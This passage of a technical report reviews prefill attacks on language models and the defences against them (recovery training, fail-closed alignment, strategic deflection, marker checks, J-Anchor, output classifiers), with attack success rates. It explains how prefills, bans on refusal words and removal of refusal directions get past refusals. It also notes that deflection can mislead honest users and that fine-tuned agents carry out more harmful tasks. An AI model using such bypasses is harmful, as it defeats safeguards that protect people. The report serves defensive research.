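Providers could reasonably leave these controls in place and check the output instead, because developers have uses for them that an instruction can't fully replace. The developer who answered RaoulDrake said OpenAI's restriction "significantly hampers our ability to enforce constraints". The researcher who started the forum thread on continuing messages wanted to insert a word partway through an answer and study what the model wrote next.

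A prefill can also make a model safer. In Mistral's example, a user's message persuades a model to ignore its safety instructions. Mistral then moves those instructions into a prefill, worded as the assistant's promise to answer with care, and reports that this makes such attacks much harder. It gives no success rates, but the idea fits Qi and colleagues' finding that even base models refused most of the time when given the opening words of a refusal.

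This defence works only when the developer writes the prefill and the attacker is a user who can only send messages. An attacker who calls the API directly can use prefill to help the attack. A provider that removes prefill stops dangerous callers from using it, but also takes a possible defence away from developers of public products.

An output check doesn't depend on how the answer began. If the party bot's software searches each answer for the venue's address before sending it, it can catch a leak caused by a prefill, a banned "Sorry" or a persuasive question, whereas blocking prefill prevents only the first kind.

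OpenAI already checks some output this way. According to its *Using GPT-5.6*, classifiers look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model writes, and can block an answer or pause it for several seconds during a review. OpenAI warns that the classifiers sometimes interfere with legitimate work, particularly where attackers and defenders ask for similar things.

OpenAI's chat interface also has a moderation option that callers can turn on to check both the request and the answer. It can help developers protect a product from its users, but an attacker who calls the interface directly can leave it off. To protect against direct callers, the provider has to run a check that they can't disable.

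The case for keeping logit bias and sampling settings is strongest, because there is little evidence that either adds much to an attack on a current commercial model. The case for keeping prefill is weaker, because it sharply raised attack success rates in several controlled tests. A provider can reject a final assistant message with one simple rule, whereas a classifier has to recognise each kind of harm, and OpenAI names only two subjects for its real-time checks. Until such checks cover more subjects, a provider that accepts prefills relies largely on the model's own refusals to stop other harmful requests, and prefills are good at bypassing those refusals.

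## Training and output checks that survive control of the opening

Rejecting prefills at the interface doesn't protect a model that people run themselves, and a provider that still allows prefills needs another safeguard. Developers have tried training models to refuse even after a compliant opening, correcting a model while it writes, and checking the text with separate software.

### Training on answers that start badly and recover

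Qi and colleagues traced the weakness to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so they trained on answers in which the refusal comes late. Each example puts the first k tokens of a harmful answer in the assistant's turn after a harmful request, and the model learns to continue with a refusal. For the party bot, an example might start "The venue is" and then switch to "Sorry, I can't share that."

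The training minimises

0.2 × [−ln P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−ln P(y′ | x′)],

averaged over the examples. The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful opening. It does not teach the model to write that opening, which serves only as context. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, so that the model's other behaviour stays the same. In half of the cases k is 0, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100.

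The researchers applied this to Llama 2's seven-billion-parameter chat model, using 256 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates on the HEx-PHI requests.

| Attack | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request by a search program | 36.5% | 18.4% |
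| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retraining seemed to reduce general helpfulness only slightly. In a test, the retrained model beat an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8% before retraining.

All the prefills in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested 500-token prefills on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had received the same kind of training. The trained model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the request set, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. The training still helped far beyond the lengths it covered, but an attacker using a long harmful prefill would get past it about half the time.

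The protection also wore off quickly. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the retrained Gemma's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that further training on harmless data reduced safety less in their retrained model than in the original. That can be true even if the retrained model loses much of its protection against prefills.

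A general helpfulness test can also miss one of the main drawbacks of recovery training, which is that the model may refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used recovery training as a baseline and tested it on 50 such questions from a set called XSTest. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of them before the training and 26% afterwards. Gemma 2 9B still answered all of them, but the training lowered the average success rate of six attacks only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Qwen2.5-14B became safer and answered slightly more of the harmless questions, but its conversation quality score dropped from 7.0 to 4.8 out of 10.

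### Several refusal signals instead of one

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power fails. In four models, removing one direction from the internal state disabled refusal, and six attacks on the user's message all weakened that direction, by as much as 83%.

Their method trains a model to refuse in several independent ways. It starts by finding the direction that currently does most to produce refusals. The software then removes that direction from the model's internal state and trains the model to refuse without it. In the next round it finds a new direction, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds in all. If the columns of a matrix Q span the directions found so far (at right angles to one another and of length 1), the internal state h becomes

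h − QQᵀh,

which has no component left along any of them. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

If an attack disables each of five signals independently with probability 0.5, all five fail about 3% of the time. In practice, a single attack may weaken several signals together, so the researchers tested the trained models. With all ten directions removed, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 1% of requests. The rate was 97% for a version trained by removing only the latest direction in each round. The six attacks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but never disabled all of them.

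These attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training methods. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% could be due to chance.

Coalson and Hong then prefilled the answers with 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative opening. The average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate differed widely between models. It was at most 5.5% on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but 83.5% to 87.5% on Llama 3 8B. The reported figures imply an average of 5% to 6% for the four models other than Llama 3.

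Llama 3's result is hard to reconcile with the theory. The researchers showed most clearly in this model that refusal survives the loss of ten directions, and attacks on the user's message had their lowest average success rate against it, at 0.5%. Yet redundant signals evidently don't guarantee a refusal once the answer has begun. Kwon found that the only compact point of failure was a position in the text, which offers a likely reason. If all the signals lead to a refusal only at the opening, a prefill can bypass them together.

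However, the two studies disagree about how refusal normally works. Kwon tried removing directions, groups of directions, layers and attention heads, and no single removal selectively disabled refusal. Heavier removal made the output unusable. Kwon used smaller models, so the structure of refusal may vary by model. That could also explain the uneven results under prefill. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need training on prefills. They compared their prefill results only with the undefended models, so it isn't clear whether their method beats recovery training against this attack.

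The method is particularly useful for open-weight models because it makes abliteration harder. The researchers recomputed the main refusal directions in each defended model and removed them one at a time, as someone editing a downloaded copy might. Four defended models then gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of requests, compared with 52% to 92.5% for the undefended versions. The method also made repeated attempts less effective. After 7,200 randomly altered versions of each request, the attack success rate on Llama 2 was 14%, compared with 98% without the method.

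The training does have a downside for ordinary users. On average, the five models answered 79.6% of the XSTest questions after it, down from 92.4%, and Llama 2 dropped from 72% to 46%. The training data included 200 other XSTest questions, so the loss could be larger on less familiar kinds of question.

### Answering a different question

Recovery training and fail-closed alignment both rely on the model writing a refusal, and a caller who can ban refusal words may be able to prevent it. Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to give a harmless, related answer that needs no refusal words. They call this strategic deflection.

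They started with 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o turn each into a harmless question on the same topic. For example, a request for ways to steal from a museum became a question about how museums protect their collections. Another model answered both versions, beginning both answers with the same phrase of agreement. Repeating this with 34 phrases gave 3,400 pairs of answers.

The training then rewarded the model for preferring the harmless answer to the harmful request. Because both answers opened identically, the model had to learn the difference from what came after the opening. The training loss was

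−ln σ(β ln P(safe answer) − β ln P(harmful answer)) − λ ln P(safe answer),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. The first part widens the gap between the two answers, and the second directly raises the probability of the safe one.

The next table gives success rates for the attack that forces an affirmative opening and penalises refusal words.

| Model | Original | Recovery training | Deflection |
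|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | Not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | Not tested | 13.1% |

Recovery training did much worse here than in Qi and colleagues' own prefill tests, probably because the attack penalised the words that the training had taught the model to use. Deflection did better, but the result depended heavily on the training method. With the same data and a more common method, direct preference optimization, the attack succeeded 72.6% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B.

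The attack also closely resembled the training, since both used a generic phrase of agreement. Rachidy and colleagues did not test a prefill that had already begun the harmful content, or an attacker who noticed the deflection and adjusted the opening, either of which would be a harder test.

Deflection could mislead an honest user in a way that a refusal can't. Suppose the party bot learns to deflect, and the host, who is entitled to know the venue, asks for it. If the bot replies "Sorry, I can't share that", the host knows to look elsewhere. If it replies "Sure! Most guests will find the venue easy to reach by bus", the host may take that as an answer and not realise that the bot is withholding anything. A user who asks a medical or security question might act on a reply that answers a different one.

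This probably happens rarely in ordinary use. Without an attack, the trained Llama 2 and Mistral models still used refusal language for 98.0% and 92.1% of harmful requests, almost as often as before training. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 95.8% to 85.6%, so some deflection may have spread to plain requests. These figures come from a list of phrases that includes ordinary words such as "legal" and "responsible". The original Mistral refused 93.3% of the requests by that list, but a judge model rated 36.2% of its answers unsafe. At least 29% of its answers were therefore counted as both refusals and unsafe.

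Honest developers who use prefills are more exposed to deflection, because the model learned to deflect when a response opens affirmatively. A developer who prefills the start of a report on a sensitive but legitimate topic could get a fluent report on something else. The researchers found almost no loss on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but those tests contain few questions that a model might mistake for harmful ones. They don't mention misleading answers when they discuss limitations.

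### Restoring refusal partway through

Other defences leave the model's parameters unchanged and act while it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses the finding that the marker for a new assistant turn brings out the model's harm signal even deep inside an answer. In one version, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation every 100 tokens or so, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the answer continue. A second, quicker version adds the marker and applies a simple classifier, or probe, to the model's internal state there, without generating any more text.

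Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill. Inserting the marker raised this to over 95%, even with 500-token prefills. Outsiders can't use the probe on such a model because it needs the model's internal state. On open-weight models, the probe caught nearly every harmful continuation with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. It also lasted much better than recovery training. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless instructions, it still caught over 99% of harmful continuations with 100-token prefills.

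*J-Anchor* goes further and corrects the model's internal state. Its software measures how strongly that state points towards refusal words, such as "sorry", and harm words, such as "illegal". Both signals weakened as a harmful prefill got longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level for harmless requests, but the harm signal was still above that level.

The software takes its first measurement just before the answer, where the caller's prefill can't affect it. The target for the refusal signal is

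ρ × (the larger of the refusal and harm signals before the answer),

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. Whenever the refusal signal is below the target during the prefill, the software adds the difference. It does the same while the model writes, but only once the signal has dropped below its starting level. If a request scores 1 for refusal and 2 for harm before the answer, and ρ is 3, the target is 6. A refusal signal of 0.5 partway through the prefill would then get a correction of 5.5. Requests with weak signals at the start receive no correction.

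The same paper tested both versions of the marker method on newer models. The table gives the success rate of a 500-token prefill on 313 harmful requests, followed by the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that the model refused without a prefill.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% / 7.6% | 92.3% / 12.0% | 91.7% / 6.0% |
| Marker with a short continuation | 6.4% / 40.8% | 0.3% / 37.6% | 0.0% / 48.0% |
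| Marker with a probe | 0.3% / 8.4% | 8.9% / 60.4% | 1.3% / 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 6.4% |

All three methods stopped most of the attacks, so they differ mainly in false refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* had reported far fewer for its own method on Gemma 2 9B, with 6.2% for the short continuation and 0.4% for the probe. Part of the gap comes from how refusals were counted, because the earlier figures include only those the check triggered, while the later ones also include the model's own. That can't explain a rise from 12.0% to 60.4% on Gemma 4. The probe may transfer badly to some newer models, or the second team's version may have differed from the original. Each paper found its own method best, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

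On Qwen3.5-4B, the *J-Anchor* correction worked better on the model's own text than on the prefill. Correcting only the prefill left attack success rates of 7% to 18%, depending on the request set, while correcting only the model's own text left 1% to 5%. Kwon, by contrast, restored some refusals by adding the harm signal to the first half of the response, which included the prefill, and almost none by adding it to the second half. The results are hard to compare because J-Anchor adds a refusal signal rather than a harm signal and keeps correcting throughout the answer.

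The correction can make a model less accurate if the software applies it too widely. Without the rule that exempts low-risk requests, Qwen's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%. On Gemma 4, corrections in random directions cut the attack's success rate almost as much as the real ones, so any disturbance may be enough to stop that model from giving a harmful answer. The method was weaker on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of the long prefills still worked.

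### Whether a model can notice the prefill

A model that recognised an opening as someone else's text could in principle disregard it. Wang and colleagues tested recognition and behaviour separately and found almost no correlation between them across eight models (r = 0.08). When they prefilled about 25 words that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model followed the text in 28% of cases but later identified it as foreign. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything.

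Detection depends heavily on how researchers ask. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. In transcripts of an AI agent behaving badly, it disowned 88% of the inserted behaviour. The researchers had no genuine examples of such behaviour from the model for comparison, so it may have been rejecting the conduct regardless of who wrote the text.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a more explicit test, in which Llama-3.1-70B is told there is a 50% chance researchers wrote its opening. The model has to answer the question in full and then give a verdict on who wrote the beginning. That order suits a study of self-recognition, but as a defence the verdict would come too late, because the user would already have the answer. A model would need to detect the prefill within the first few tokens of its own text and then change course, and Opus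 4.5 often detected the prefill without changing course.

### Checking the answer from outside

An output classifier checks an answer's text regardless of who wrote the first words, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI run such classifiers on some answers.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested two such classifiers on conversations with a 500-token harmful prefill. Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 91% to 95%, depending on the request set, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 blocked 96% to 99.6%. These were easy cases because the caller's prefill contained a lot of harmful text to detect. After a prefill of five harmless-looking words, a classifier has nothing harmful to detect until the model has written more, so it has to keep checking the output as the model generates it.

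The classifier needs to read the prefill as well as the model's continuation, or it can miss a harmful answer whose most revealing part is in the prefill. It also needs to read any reasoning that the user can see. In the study of fifty open-weight models, several reasoning models put the harmful material there and refused in the final answer.

Classifiers sometimes stop harmless answers too. Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but only 1.3% on XSTest, which is meant to provoke false alarms. Granite Guardian flagged 3.1% on MMLU and 8.6% on XSTest. A developer who tested either classifier on just one of these sets could badly misjudge how often it would interrupt honest users.

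A classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still block more honest users than attackers, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones.

Output checks also require computation. A provider that waits for the finished answer needs only one check, but has to hold the answer back or risk showing the user harmful text. Checking during generation avoids that choice but takes more computation. If a classifier rereads a 1,000-token answer from the start every 100 tokens, it processes 5,500 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* measured nearly half a second and 938 megabytes of memory for one classifier check on a 10,000-token answer, compared with about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes for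 its own probe, which reuses computation the model has already done.

A classifier protects only against the kinds of harm it can recognise. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on AI agents that write and run code. With either classifier, an agent based on Llama 3.1 refused only 12.2% of harmful tasks. A classifier developed for conversations may mistake a dangerous command for ordinary code.

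Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off all of these checks, as well as J-Anchor's corrections. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this for its own method.

### A refusal opening as a safeguard

Developers can also use prefill as a defence. Hahm and colleagues showed why an agent might need one by training chat models further on harmless web and coding tasks. This made the models more capable but less likely to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on harmless web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, while the share of harmful web tasks it carried out rose from 23.8% to 61.9%.

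The researchers then prefilled the trained agent's responses with "I can't". It refused all 63 harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. In coding, its success on harmless tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%, while refusals of harmful ones rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%.

A less blunt opening worked better. The researchers had a language model propose 100 openings over 20 rounds and scored each one on harmless tasks completed and harmful tasks refused. On average across several models, the best openings raised refusals by 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points in each. Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when the opening was placed in the response, compared with 14.3% when text chosen in the same way was added to the user's message.

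Like the safety prefill that Mistral recommends, this helps only when the developer, and not the attacker, writes the opening.

### How the defences compare

| Defence | Comes with downloaded weights? | Tested against attackers who adapt? | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Yes, but further training can weaken it | Partly; long prefills and penalties on refusal words often defeat it | From almost nothing to refusing most harmless questions that sound dangerous |
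| Fail-closed alignment | Yes, and it resists removal of refusal directions | Partly; three attacks targeted the defended models, but the prefills were fixed | Answers about 80% of such questions, down from 92% |
| Strategic deflection | Yes | No | May mislead users; nobody has measured how often |
| Marker checks | No | Not in the main tests | False refusals range from under 1% to 60%, depending on the model and study |
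| J-Anchor | No | No | Up to about 5 points more false refusals on the three main models |
| Output classifier | No | Not with prefills designed to avoid detection | Delay, and false alarms of up to 13% on some harmless tests |
| Refusal opening | No | No | Success on harmless tasks falls by about 2 to 38 percentage points, depending on the opening and the kind of task |

A provider can train the model to recover from a bad opening and also run a classifier, so that an attacker has to get past both. Hahm and colleagues found a modest gain from layering defenses. Adding WildGuard to their best opening raised the Llama coding agent's refusal rate from 35.6% to 39.1%, with no further loss on harmless tasks.

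For open-weight models, only the three training methods remain in place after a download. Recovery training addresses prefills directly, but its effect fades with further training. Fail-closed alignment resists edits to the weights but left Llama 3 8B vulnerable to prefills. Deflection can survive a ban on refusal words, but its paper reports tests against only one such attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suggests that the order of training also matters, since training in stages improved resistance to prefills.

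An earlier method, DeepRefusal, combines some of these ideas by removing a refusal direction and using prefilled openings during training. Coalson and Hong found that attacks through the user's message succeeded against it 3.3% of the time, about twice the rate for their own method, but they didn't report how DeepRefusal performed under prefill.
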